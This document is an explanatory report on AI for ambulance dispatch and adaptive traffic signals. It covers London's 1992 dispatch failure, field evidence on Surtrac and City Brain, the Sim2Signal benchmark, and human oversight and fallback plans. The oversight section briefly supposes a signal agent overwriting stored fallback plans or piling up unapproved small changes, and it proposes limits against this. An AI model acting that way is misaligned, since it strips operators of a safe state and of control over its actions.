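The obvious rule for choosing a vehicle is to send the nearest one. The problem is that this can leave an area without cover. Suppose ambulance A is 4 minutes from a caller and ambulance B is 6 minutes away. There is a 0.3 probability that someone else near A will call before either ambulance is free again. That second caller would wait 15 minutes if A had gone, or 4 if it had stayed. The expected total waiting time is

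send A: 4 + 0.3 × 15 = 8.5 minutes

send B: 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2 minutes

Sending B is better on average, but it makes the first caller wait two minutes longer to prepare for a second call that probably won't come. If the probability of a second call were below about 18%, sending A would be better on average as well as for the first caller.

The total also gives every minute equal weight. Sending B makes the first caller wait 2 minutes longer but saves the possible second caller an average of 3.3 minutes. If a minute matters more than 1.65 times as much to the first caller as to the second, A should go. That is often true of a cardiac arrest, where survival without treatment falls by 7% to 10% for every minute, according to research that the EMVLight paper cites. The choice of vehicle therefore depends on how well someone has ranked the call's urgency.

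The choice between A and B also depends on travel times that nobody knows exactly. Researchers at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, have built an AI framework to predict ambulance speeds through city traffic. Better predictions would make the comparison more reliable. Signal preemption can also help, because if it cut B's journey to 5 minutes, the first caller would lose only one minute by waiting for B.

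### London's dispatch failure

In 1992, the London Ambulance Service tried to automate choosing which ambulance to send. Until then, staff wrote each call on a paper form, a conveyor belt carried it across the control room, and other staff chose an ambulance. The new system was meant to propose one in most cases. Some call takers could send it without a specialist's help if it was less than 11 minutes away.

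The service switched over fully at 7 a.m. on 26 October, with no paper backup. The official inquiry, South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), found that the software was incomplete and that not all staff had finished their training. The software still had 81 known faults, including 46 in categories that meant worse service for patients.

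The main weakness was that the system needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons in the vehicle. Some reports got lost in radio blackspots, and some crews pressed the wrong button or none at all. As the day got busier, the errors reinforced each other:

- With wrong positions and statuses, the software sent two ambulances to one incident or overlooked a closer one.
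- It generated warnings about missing information faster than staff could deal with them, and the growing list slowed the system down.
- Patients waited longer, so people called again to ask where the ambulance was, and new callers struggled to get through.
- Frustrated crews became more likely to report their status incorrectly, which made the next choice worse.

On 26 October, average ringing times peaked at around 10 minutes. The service carried fewer patients than on an average October day, although managers said it had been unusually busy. Much of the extra demand came from repeat calls. The inquiry concluded that the computer had not failed in a technical sense on 26 and 27 October and had worked as its designers intended, but the design was flawed.

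The rule of sending the nearest vehicle also made matters worse. The software ignored which station an ambulance came from, so successive calls often took crews further from their stations, into streets they didn't know. An allocator who knew the crews might have noticed this, but the new layout of the control room made it harder for staff to spot and correct mistakes.

Staff went back to a partly manual system, which crashed on 4 November. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance was sent out, and after three weeks the memory ran out. The backup computer didn't take over because nobody had set it up to work with the partly manual system. Staff switched to paper, and there was little disruption because it was the middle of the night.

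Virginia Bottomley, then Health Secretary, told Parliament that the inquiry had found failures on all sides (Hansard, 1993). Some newspapers had blamed the breakdown for deaths, but the inquiry noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

The inquiry still supported computerised dispatch. It recommended introducing the system in stages, testing each stage before starting the next, and leaving automatic allocation by call takers until last. Until the data were almost completely accurate, automation should "assist rather than replace" human operators. The same advice applies to an AI tool. Satellite positioning can locate an ambulance, but it can't show whether the crew has finished with a patient, and even a better algorithm will allocate ambulances badly if that information is wrong.

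### Ranking the call

AI tools for call triage can transcribe a call as it happens, look for signs of an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, and suggest a priority or a question to ask. Their usefulness depends partly on what happens after an alert. Suppose 10 of 1,000 callers are reporting a cardiac arrest. A tool that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other calls will produce 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones.

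If every alert automatically sent the nearest ambulance with preemption, false alarms would occupy ambulances and disrupt traffic all day. If an alert only prompts the call taker to ask whether the patient is breathing normally, a false alarm takes a few seconds. The tool also misses one cardiac arrest in ten. A miss does little harm if the call taker still ranks the call independently, but it could be fatal if the software could move a call down the queue without anyone checking.

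A cautious service would therefore let the software suggest a higher priority but require a person to approve a lower one. Staff would also choose which ambulance to send when the nearest one is the only cover for its area, and decide how much to delay other traffic. They can decide well only if they have time to question the software's suggestions. On the first day of London's system, staff had so many warnings that some scrolled off the screen before anyone had read them.

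## How much do they improve traffic on real streets?

On the roads studied, adaptive signals often shorten drivers' trips, and reported gains of 10% to 30% are common. In a few places they have slowed traffic. Most of the figures come from a system's developers, its supplier or the government that runs it, and some tests compare the new system with signal timings that no longer suited the traffic. The published gains therefore probably overstate what the software itself adds.

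### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has some of the best-documented field tests. A small computer in each roadside cabinet groups approaching cars into clusters and calculates the order of letting them through that causes the least total delay. It also sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the cars it is about to release, so that they can include those cars in their own plans. The computer plans up to two minutes ahead and can revise the plan every second, while the ordinary signal controller still enforces minimum green and clearance times. Surtrac expanded from nine junctions in 2012 to 18 later, with plans for 49 by early 2015, according to *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments*.

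In the strongest test of Surtrac, Khattak, Magalotti and Fontaine (2019) compared traffic with the system on and off in a corridor of 23 junctions, using GPS-tracked test drives and location data from other vehicles. Comparing the same streets in both conditions rules out explanations such as a new road layout. It also rules out a change of season if the two sets of measurements are taken close together.

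Cars stopped significantly less often with Surtrac on. Westbound trips on the corridor's two main roads, Baum and Center, were faster in both rush hours. Six months of vehicle data also showed that travel times had become more predictable. At midday, however, westbound traffic on Center moved more slowly with Surtrac on. Surtrac's developers helped collect the data, so the test was not fully independent.

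Adaptive control has slowed some traffic in Pittsburgh as well as in Arizona, where travel time rose 43% on part of Bell Road.

The first test of Surtrac had a weaker design and found a larger improvement. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) compared drives through nine junctions under the old signals in March 2012 with drives under the new system that June. Travel time fell by 26% overall and waiting time by 41%.

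| Period | Old control | Travel time | Stops | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | Mostly coordinated plans | −30% | −29% | −48% |
| Midday | Mostly uncoordinated, vehicle-actuated | −33% | −53% | −50% |
| Afternoon rush | Mostly coordinated plans | −23% | −9% | −36% |
| Early evening | Mostly uncoordinated, vehicle-actuated | −18% | −35% | −28% |

Smith and colleagues attribute the large midday gain to heavy traffic that the uncoordinated signals handled badly. That cannot explain the whole result, because Surtrac did about as well against the coordinated plans used in the rush hours. Weighted by traffic volume, travel time fell by about 25% in the two rush hours and about 26% in the other two periods. Traffic was also roughly 5% heavier in June, which should have worked against Surtrac.

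However, the team drove the 12 busiest routes only three times in each period under each system, plus one extra Friday rush hour. With so few runs, one unusually slow or fast day can noticeably change an average, and the paper gives no margins of error. In every period except midday, four of the 12 routes got worse on at least one measure. The test drives also could not measure the effects on quieter routes or pedestrians. The developers planned to make the signals respond faster to people pressing the crossing button.

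The CMF Clearinghouse (2018), a US database of crash studies, lists a safety study of nine Surtrac sites in Pittsburgh. The sites had 30 crashes over an average of two years each before Surtrac and 13 over an average of five years each after it, so the crash rate per site fell from about 1.7 a year to 0.3. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, and better timing alone is unlikely to have prevented five out of six crashes.

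### How an outdated plan inflates the gain

A before-and-after test measures the effect of everything that changed, including the replacement of old timings. Suppose drivers wait an average of 60 seconds at a group of junctions whose timing plan is several years old, and an adaptive system reduces the wait to 45 seconds. The test would measure a 15-second reduction, but an engineer could have achieved 12 seconds of that by counting the traffic again and calculating a new fixed plan.

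Compared with the fresh plan, the adaptive system cuts delay by only 3 seconds, or 6%. The 25% cut that would appear in a press release is measured against the old plan. Of the 15 seconds saved in that comparison, 12 come from timings that match current traffic, which a fixed plan could also have provided.

Retiming takes a traffic count and some of an engineer's time, while the vendor put the cost of Maricopa County's pilot at more than $100,000 per junction. A city that knew only about the 25% might buy new equipment for junctions that mainly needed a new timing plan.

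Comparing an adaptive system with the old plan is still reasonable, because many cities don't retime their signals regularly and their drivers really would save 15 seconds. A new fixed plan also goes out of date as traffic changes, while an adaptive system keeps adjusting, so the adaptive system's advantage should grow over the years. The most useful comparison for a city would be between an adaptive system and a programme of regular retiming, including what that programme costs.

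In Surtrac's first test, the old rush-hour plans dated from early 2011 and were only about a year old, but the neighbourhood was changing quickly. A new department store had made it possible to convert part of a one-way ring road to two-way traffic, and traffic was still increasing. The central junction had a single fixed plan that was not coordinated with the other eight junctions. Smith and colleagues also suspected that the old morning plan favoured the ring road, because three of the four routes that got worse under Surtrac used that road. A third set of drives, under newly calculated plans for all nine junctions, would have shown how much of the 26% improvement came from Surtrac's second-by-second control.

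According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025), an AI system made a change familiar to traffic engineers at one junction in the city in April 2025, lengthening the east–west phase and shortening the south–north phase. Average speed rose by 14.4% and stops per vehicle fell by 10.6%, even though traffic was 3.3% heavier.

An engineer with a new traffic count could have found the same adjustment with Webster's formula. The software may still have been useful for detecting that the junction needed it. The platform provides monitoring and congestion alerts for 33,000 junctions, far more than engineers could visit regularly. But this result is evidence only that the software can find badly timed junctions, not that it can control well-timed ones better than existing methods do.

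### City Brain and citywide claims

City Brain, a platform from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, analyses traffic data and adjusts signals in Hangzhou. Over one year it controlled the lights at 128 junctions, and average speed on those roads rose by 15.3%, according to Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China*. China Daily reported in December 2017 that traffic in the city's Xiaoshan district had become 11% faster since September 2016. Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* reports that speeds in Xiaoshan rose by 15%, but only on roads with automated signal control. *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou* (Guo and Leong, 2025) also reports gains in pilot corridors.

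These percentage increases in speed are slightly larger than the percentage cuts in travel time. A car that travels 15% faster covers the same distance in 13% less time, so a 23-minute trip takes 20 minutes. That matches the three-minute average saving Alibaba reports for Xiaoshan, if the whole trip is on roads with automated signals.

Crediting City Brain with the increase requires knowing how old the previous signal timings were and whether traffic also sped up on similar roads without the system. Speeds can change over a year because of a new metro line, finished roadworks or a change in the number of cars.

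Claims about Hangzhou as a whole go much further than these measurements. Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* credits City Brain with most of Hangzhou's improvement in a ranking of congested cities, from 5th in 2016 to 57th in 2018. But a city's rank also depends on congestion in the other cities, so Hangzhou could have moved down the list without any change in its own traffic if congestion had worsened enough in 52 of them.

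Signals at 128 junctions also seem unlikely to have such a large effect on a city of Hangzhou's size. If those roads account for 5% of the city's driving time and trips on them take 13% less time, the city's total falls by 0.05 × 13%, or 0.65%. The system would need to cover far more roads, or relieve bottlenecks whose queues block many other streets, to change the citywide figure noticeably. Total driving time could rise if faster roads attracted more traffic or if the signals held cars back on unmeasured streets.

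Some published figures are inconsistent with each other. For Beijing's Tongzhou district, ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* gives a 15.6% rise in average speed and a 32.5% fall in average travel time on major roads. Over a fixed distance, that rise in speed would cut travel time by only 13.5%, so the two figures must come from different trips, different hours or different ways of averaging.

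Google's Green Light is more modest than City Brain. It uses driving data from Google Maps to recommend changes to existing signal timings, and a city's engineers decide whether to make them. Google said in October 2023 that the project covered 70 junctions in 12 cities and that early figures showed the potential for up to 30% fewer stops. That 30% is the best case, so it gives little idea of what an average junction would gain.

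### Do these results apply to trained controllers?

Surtrac calculates a schedule from a model of approaching traffic rather than learning a policy by trial and error, so its results are not evidence that reinforcement learning works on real streets. In June 2024, Zeng and colleagues wrote that no city had deployed a reinforcement-learning signal controller. They attributed this to research that used oversimplified junctions and road networks.

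Their statement describes the situation in 2024, and cities have started using new AI systems since then. It is unclear how many use reinforcement learning. The Shanghai government describes its model as trained on police strategies and road network rules, which could mean several methods. Press accounts of Beijing's signal agents don't identify a training method either. Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning therefore still comes from simulations, and the value of that evidence depends on how well a controller performs when conditions differ from those it was trained in.

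### Testing the simulation gap

The simulation gap is the performance a controller loses when it runs outside the simulator it was trained in. Sim2Signal, a benchmark Al Rafi and colleagues published in September 2026, measures this loss by changing one thing at a time. They trained controllers in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, then ran them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. Before introducing any problem, they adjusted the two simulators until average travel times agreed within about 19 seconds.

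They then created four kinds of mismatch:

- In the observation gap, sensors miscount cars, fail completely or cover only the last part of a queue.
- In the action gap, the signals carry out a command late or refuse a change of phase that the rules forbid.
- In the gap in traffic dynamics, vehicles accelerate, brake and follow each other differently.
- In the reward gap, the city's goals differ from the reward used in training.

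The tests covered 33 versions of these problems on ten road networks in the United States, Germany and China, each with one to 16 signals. Al Rafi and colleagues tried 18 remedies on two of the learned controllers described earlier, DQN and PressLight.

The losses could be very large. The next table shows average travel times, in seconds, at a single junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, one of the two networks where the controllers' performance fell the most. With matched simulators and no added problem, the DQN controller averaged 127 seconds.

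| Problem | DQN, no remedy | DQN, best remedy | Max-pressure | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors cover only the last 100 metres | 2,333 | 127 | 123 | 183 |
| Signals respond 20 seconds late | 2,171 | 139 | 280 | Not tested |
| Snow | 2,187 | 143 | 301 | 223 |

When the sensors detected less, trips under the trained controller without a remedy took about 13 times as long as under a clock-based plan. In snow, they took about ten times as long. With the 20-second delay and no remedy, 112 vehicles finished their trips in the simulated hour, compared with 1,370 under the best remedy. Max-pressure, which needs no training, was much less sensitive to all three problems, although it still performed worse with the delay and in snow.

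Controllers on real streets also tend to have a limited view of traffic. According to the detector handbooks that Al Rafi and colleagues cite, video detectors cover about 60 metres from the stop line, and most loop installations cover 35 metres or less. A controller trained on complete queues would therefore receive unfamiliar data at most real junctions.

### Late commands

Delayed action caused the highest typical loss of any problem in the benchmark. For example, suppose 12 cars are waiting on the east–west road, which has a green light. The controller decides every 10 seconds, but each command takes 20 seconds to reach the lights, and its last two commands, both for east–west green, have yet to take effect. At 0.5 cars a second, 10 cars will leave before a new command takes effect. If the controller bases that command on the current 12 cars, it will extend the green for a queue that will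 have shrunk to two, while traffic builds up on the other road.

A method called Delayed-Q corrects this by predicting what the junction will look like when the command arrives. It learns a model of the traffic, uses it to simulate the commands already on their way, and chooses an action for the predicted queue of two.

On a network of 16 junctions in Tempe, Arizona, a 20-second delay in the controller's commands raised average travel time from 76 seconds to 554. Delayed-Q reduced it to 96 seconds. Training the controller with the delay but without prediction reduced it only to 390, so most of the improvement came from the prediction.

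Delayed-Q and a similar method, PRLight, still helped when the actual delay was longer than the assumed 20 seconds. With a 60-second delay at the Tempe junctions, average travel time was 140 seconds with Delayed-Q and 526 seconds without a remedy for the delay.

The methods did not always help much, although Al Rafi and colleagues describe them as working across the networks and settings they tested. At a single junction in Hangzhou, a 20-second delay added 243 seconds to travel time under the DQN controller, and the best remedy only reduced that increase to 212 seconds. With PressLight and a 30-second delay at the same junction, PRLight made the increase larger, from 369 seconds to 454.

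Such long delays are also probably not common everywhere. The benchmark bases them on signals that show drivers a countdown, where a change has to wait until the countdown ends. At junctions without a countdown, signals can respond much faster. Surtrac, for example, could extend a green one second at a time. Yellow, all-red and minimum green times still delay a change of phase, but a controller can be trained to account for these fixed rules.

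The other kind of action gap comes from rules that forbid some phase changes. In several versions of this test, the rules blocked about 43% of the changes the simulator had allowed. This did relatively little damage, and all the remedies reduced the damage. The simplest addition was a filter that replaces a forbidden choice with the controller's next-best legal one.

### A remedy can make things worse

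No remedy worked reliably for problems with sensors, traffic dynamics or rewards. The same method helped at one location and did harm at another. The next table shows how much travel time each problem added for the DQN controller, before and after a remedy.

| Problem | Remedy | Where it helped | Where it hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors in vehicle counts | Train with many random sensor faults | Bullhead City, one junction: 989 s → 24 s | Ingolstadt, one junction: 10 s → 65 s |
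| Heavily loaded vehicles | Adjust the simulator's response to match observed traffic | Bullhead City, one junction: 58 s → 10 s | Cologne, three junctions: 183 s → 340 s |

The remedy in the first row is domain randomisation, which prepares a controller for many possible conditions by varying them during training. Its results are mixed, probably in part because a controller prepared for serious faults becomes worse at handling good data. That drawback matters little in Bullhead City, where errors in the counts brought traffic almost to a standstill. The Ingolstadt junction was the least congested in the benchmark and the errors there added only 10 seconds, so the remedy could easily do more harm than good.

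Broken sensors, which are common on real roads, produced the clearest failures. In a study that Al Rafi and colleagues cite, a quarter of 2,263 motorway detectors reported no data over seven months, and the others missed 29% of their measurements on average. At seven junctions in Ingolstadt, the benchmark gave each detector a one-in-five chance of failing. Under PressLight, travel time rose by 20 seconds with no remedy and by between 91 and 575 seconds with the six remedies.

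Across the benchmark, methods that estimated what had changed, such as the true count behind a faulty reading, tended to recover more of the loss than methods that tried to make the controller ignore the change. There were many exceptions, and the size of a loss didn't predict how much of it a remedy could recover, so a city would have to test a remedy on its own network before relying on it.

DQN and PressLight gave similar results. After the best remedy, their remaining losses were within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases. The road network and the type of problem seem to matter more than the choice between these two controllers.

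### When the goal changes

Al Rafi and colleagues measured the reward gap by comparing each controller with one trained directly on the city's actual goals. They could not measure it in seconds, because a city that cares most about emissions may accept slower trips. Of the three remedies they built, only reward inference improved on the original controller. It runs several simple controllers and uses their overall scores to infer how much weight the city gives each goal.

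Reward inference keeps the original controller as one of its options, so it can never do worse than making no change. The other two remedies were limited to newly trained controllers and did worse than no remedy. The comparison would have been fairer if they could have kept the original too.

The benchmark's fairness measure was also flawed at first. It penalised a controller for letting more cars through from one approach than from another. In gridlock, hardly any cars get through from any approach, so the difference is almost zero. A controller that had brought the junction to a standstill therefore scored better than one that shared the green time fairly. Al Rafi and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time.

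### How closely the benchmark resembles a street

Sim2Signal's "real" environment is still a simulator. This lets the researchers isolate each problem, which they could not do on a street, but no one can predict from the results how much performance a particular city would lose. The tests include only vehicles, so they don't penalize a controller that keeps pedestrians waiting for several minutes.

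Some of the measured losses also come from the driving conditions rather than the controller. In the snow test, cars need about 27 seconds to reach full speed instead of about five, which would lengthen travel times under any signal system. At one junction in Cologne, snow raised the average travel time from 114 to 290 seconds under fixed timing and from 55 to 304 seconds under the DQN controller. The controller lost its whole advantage over the fixed plan, but much of the increase came from slow traffic.

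The benchmark's method favors the remedies. Each remedy could use up to 100 simulated hours in the "real" environment, and its published result is the average of its five best evaluations. The controller without a remedy had only one evaluation. A city that tested for one rush hour each weekday would need 20 weeks to collect 100 hours, and its drivers would experience the bad versions as well as the best five. All the results come from a single random seed, so another training run could change which remedy does best at a given junction.

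In other respects, the tests may be too easy. Most introduce one problem at a time, and the combined tests include only sensor faults. On a snowy morning, a real controller could face slow traffic, blocked cameras and a closed lane at once. The benchmark does not yet include lane closures, and Al Rafi and colleagues leave combinations of different gaps to future work.

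## Can people supervise the system and take over from it?

No single person can approve every choice a fast signal controller makes. If software chose a phase every 10 seconds at 62 junctions, the number in Beijing's Chaoyang deployment, it would make 62 × 360 = 22,320 decisions an hour. A person who takes five seconds to check each decision can check 720 an hour, so the city would need 31 people working without a break.

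Chaoyang's agents work more slowly, inspecting the network every 15 to 20 minutes, according to 北京日报. That comes to at most 248 junction checks an hour. If one check in ten led to a new plan, staff would have about 25 plans an hour to approve. At two minutes each, this would take one person about 50 minutes of every hour.

### Matching the check to the decision

People can supervise software by approving actions before they happen, watching it and stepping in, setting limits in advance, or reviewing the records afterwards. Approval gives them the most control but takes the most time. Limits take almost no time once they are set. For example, someone sets a maximum green of 45 seconds once, and it applies to all 22,320 choices.

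| Decision | Time available | Supervision that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Extend or end a green | Seconds | Limits set in advance, with a review of samples afterwards |
| Put a new plan into effect at a junction or across a district | Minutes | Approval of large changes; watching and stepping in for small ones |
| Change the objectives, the limits or the software's permissions | Weeks or months | Approval beforehand by named officials, then a review of the results |

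Small changes that don't need approval can add up to a large one. Suppose a city lets the software change a green light by up to 4 seconds per cycle without approval. In ten 90-second cycles, or 15 minutes, the software could lengthen a green from 20 seconds to 60 without anyone approving any of the changes. A second limit, on the total change since the last approved plan, would prevent this.

Reviewing the system's decisions afterwards can reveal patterns that nobody would notice live, though it's too late to help drivers who have already waited. One 100-second wait on a side road is bad luck, but if drivers there wait that long every weekday at 5 p.m., somebody should review the system's objective.

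### Article 14 in a control room

The EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the systems it classes as high-risk while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, can build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer, here the road authority, to carry out. For high-risk systems listed in Annex III, the rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

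Article 14 lists five things that the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Some of these would be much easier than others in a traffic control room.

Staff must understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. They need to know the specific limitations of a trained controller, because a manual with only a general warning of "reduced performance with limited data" would be of little use. For example, one controller in the Sim2Signal benchmark failed badly when its sensors covered only the last 100 metres of each approach. An operator who knew this would check the sensors first.

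They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article emphasises systems that give people recommendations. Operators overseeing a controller that changes the lights itself may need the warning just as much, because the controller acts without their input.

The third ability is interpreting the output correctly. Any signal engineer can read a signal plan, which consists of a cycle, splits and offsets, but working out why a neural network chose them is much harder.

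Fourth, staff must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. Traffic management centres can already override signals, but even if an operator reverses a plan in seconds, the queue it caused may still be there half an hour later. Operators also need permission to override the software on suspicion, because by the time they can prove it is wrong, a traffic jam will usually have formed.

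Finally, someone must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. For a junction, the sensible safe state is a stored signal plan that keeps the lights running. Switching the signals to flashing red would also prevent conflicting greens, but it would move far fewer cars. The button must also work when the link between the control room and the street is down, so the roadside controller needs a rule for dropping the software's commands by itself.

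Staff in a control room with all of this might still supervise badly, because the article concerns whether the design enables people to act, and a road authority also needs to know whether they would. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that checklists are simple but may reveal little about whether oversight works, while experiments with real staff are expensive and depend on the setting. A checklist would record that the stop button exists, whereas an experiment would introduce a fault on a quiet afternoon and time how long someone takes to press it.

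### The trouble with watching

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such an experiment might go badly. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies that nobody foresaw. Between emergencies, the operator monitors a process that rarely needs attention, which people struggle to do well for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. The better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets, so Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

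She also pointed out that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. Adaptive signals can easily do this. If a parked van blocks half of an approach, the controller gives that approach a longer green, and the queue stays short. The operator sees nothing unusual until the green reaches its maximum, when the controller can no longer compensate and the queue starts to grow. The operator could spot the problem earlier if the display showed how far each green had moved from its normal length, as well as the queues.

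Experiments on automation bias show that a usually reliable aid can make people much less vigilant. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that alerted them to most events. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% on the same events for students without an aid. Some also followed the aid's advice when the gauges plainly contradicted it. The percentages don't carry over to traffic control rooms, because the participants were students rather than trained operators and the task was a simulated flight. But traffic operators probably also come to rely on alerts, since someone with 62 junctions to watch has even more reason to wait for one.

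Telling staff about automation bias is a weak remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers' duties and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a control room, the context includes how many screens each person watches and how many of the last hundred alerts were false. The road authority decides most of these conditions, and the supplier may never see them.

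Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, extends this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Worse, the policies can legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person in charge of it. For example, assuring a council that operators can always step in could make it easier for a city to buy a traffic controller that fails in snow, even if the operators can't tell when it is failing.

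Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

His evidence may apply only partly to traffic. Much of it concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, where the overseer may never learn whether the algorithm was right. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Traffic operators also work on a tight schedule, but they can see within minutes whether a queue has shortened and can usually undo a bad plan. People are therefore more likely to succeed at supervising signal plans than risk scores. The argument about legitimacy still applies, since it concerns what officials accept before the system is switched on.

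### Displays, alarms and narrower authority

If a city responds to Bainbridge's concern with better alarms, the number of alarms matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose each of 62 junctions produces two false alarms an hour, so that an operator gets 124 an hour, or about one every 29 seconds. If there is also one real fault an hour, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, and a sensible operator will start clearing them without looking. London's ambulance dispatchers had this problem in 1992, when warnings scrolled off the screen unread.

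The system could group related alarms, so that a queue spilling back through five junctions raises one alarm at the bottleneck instead of five. It could also alert staff only when traffic differs sharply from the software's own forecast, as that is when the software is most likely to be wrong. But it would then raise no alarm about a severe queue that the software had correctly forecast, so staff would still need an alarm triggered by a fixed limit, such as any queue that reaches the previous junction.

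A good display would show how old its data are, because a camera that froze ten minutes ago can make a busy street look empty. The display would also show, next to each current setting, the value in the last plan a person approved.

Drills address the loss of skill more directly than displays do, though they take staff away from their normal work. They can also reveal equipment problems, such as a stop command that doesn't work on one make of controller.

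Limiting what the software can change helps even when nobody is watching. If a program can move a green by 15 seconds but can't edit the minimum green or the stored plans, people have fewer kinds of mistake to catch. Haidian, which borders Chaoyang, lengthens greens by 1 to 15 seconds, and that range is a limit of this kind if the software can't change it. Such a limit also prevents the software from making a larger correction after a serious crash. A city could let the software propose one for an operator to approve, since a crash that blocks a road for an hour leaves time for a two-minute decision.

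### How staff notice a fault

Equipment faults are the easiest to notice. The transport department in Gauteng, South Africa, has restored more than 70 priority junctions since May 2026 and connected their cameras and controllers to its management centre. According to SAnews' *Smart tech speeds up Gauteng traffic signal repairs* (2026), a response team arrives within 10 minutes of a tampering alert. Remote diagnostics report technical defects immediately, and crews complete routine repairs within 24 hours if the parts are in stock.

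None of this would catch software that works as designed but makes bad decisions, because the lamps would still light, the controller would still respond and the diagnostics would be normal. Staff would have to spot the problem in the traffic, ideally from data that the software doesn't use, such as bus travel times. Calls from the public also help, and bus drivers may notice a badly timed junction before control room staff do.

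Delay in noticing is expensive because traffic recovers more slowly than it breaks down. Go back to the main road where 27 cars arrive in each 90-second cycle and a 40-second green lets 20 leave. The queue grows by seven a cycle. If staff correct the fault after 15 minutes, or ten cycles, 70 extra cars are waiting. A 60-second green lets 30 cars leave, only three more than arrive, so the recovery takes

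70 / 3 = 23.3 cycles, or 35 minutes.

If staff need half an hour to notice, the recovery takes 70 minutes. Meanwhile the side road gets only 18 seconds of green per cycle. The real result would probably be worse, because a queue of 70 cars fills 1,750 feet of lane and the previous junction in the example is 600 feet back, so the queue would also block that junction's cross traffic.

### What the signals fall back to

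When a junction loses its connection to the central computer, it normally carries on alone. In Whangārei, New Zealand, a telecoms failure cut most of the links between the signals and the central SCATS system. A transport manager quoted by Stone in the Northern Advocate said that each set of lights would operate independently and that the phasing would be "a bit slower". In Hobart, Australia, a server failure left the roads department unable to optimise the city's signals, according to GovTech Review's *Server outage disrupted Hobart traffic system*. It also forced the ambulance service to dispatch by hand, but no emergency calls were affected.

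How well a junction works without its link to the control system depends on the time of day and its stored plan. At Auckland's Lincoln Road motorway interchange, the link failed during the morning peak. The signals ran on a default setting until staff could reboot the system, and drivers were delayed, according to NZ Transport Agency's *Delays getting onto Auckland’s Northwestern Motorway*.

While an AI controller runs the signals, nobody depends on the stored fallback plans, so a city may stop updating them. Pressing the stop button after five years without updates would return a district to timings based on five-year-old traffic. An agent with permission to edit the controller's database could also overwrite the plans. The safest arrangement is to keep the plans where the agent can't change them, recalculate them every year or two, and run them occasionally to see how they perform.

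### Montgomery County, November 2009

Montgomery County, Maryland, a suburb of Washington, lost central control of its traffic signals for two days in a failure that did not involve AI. At 3 a.m. on 4 November 2009, more than 750 signals failed to switch to their rush-hour timings, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Independent Computer Problems Snarl Commuter Travel In Washington, DC Area*. The central computer normally sent the command to lengthen green lights on busy roads and kept the signals synchronised.

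The lights kept working, so there was no sudden danger from dark junctions, but their timings were wrong. Floreen (2009), who chaired the county council's transport committee, described "the mess created by off-peak signal timing" in *What's the Story with the Lights?*. At 11 p.m. on Wednesday, after 20 hours and two rush hours, engineers still didn't know the cause. The county offered free bus rides.

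Toregas's memo to county councillors, *Update of Interagency Technology Policy and Coordination Committee (ITPCC) report* (2009), reprints a Washington Post account of what went wrong. The computer and its modem had stopped exchanging information with the signals. The computer was about 30 years old, so the county called in the firm that had bought its manufacturer. Finding the fix took more than 40 hours. Officials called the fault "a single point of failure", meaning that one broken part had disabled the system despite its backups. Jeff Schiller, who ran the computer network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the newspaper that backups add complexity, which makes failures harder to diagnose.

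On Thursday night, the county executive announced that engineers had restored the connection and that most signals were responding again. After this central fix, crews still had to deal with individual malfunctioning signals (The Washington Times, 2009).

Sending people out to retime the signals by hand would not have been much faster. If a crew needs 20 minutes for each junction, including the drive, 750 junctions take 250 crew-hours. Ten crews would have needed 25 hours of nonstop work, and traffic would have slowed their drives. They could have retimed the 50 worst junctions in under two hours, but only if the county already had a list of those junctions and the right settings to enter.

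This failure was obvious, and everyone knew roughly what the signals should have been doing, but it still took almost two days to repair. If an AI system gradually chose worse timings in one district, its operators would have much less information to help them notice and fix the problem.

The county knew the computer was a risk before it failed. It had approved a replacement project in 2007, and officials told councillors that the failed equipment was more than 25 years old (Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (2009)). Toregas, the council's technology adviser, called waiting for systems to break before fixing them "unsustainable as a policy". Signal control failed again in 2010, before the county had finished making all its lights able to run without the central computer. The replacement cost $25 million and was in place by June 2012, about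 three years earlier than first planned (Washington Examiner's *New Montgomery County traffic system replaces room-size computer* (2012)).

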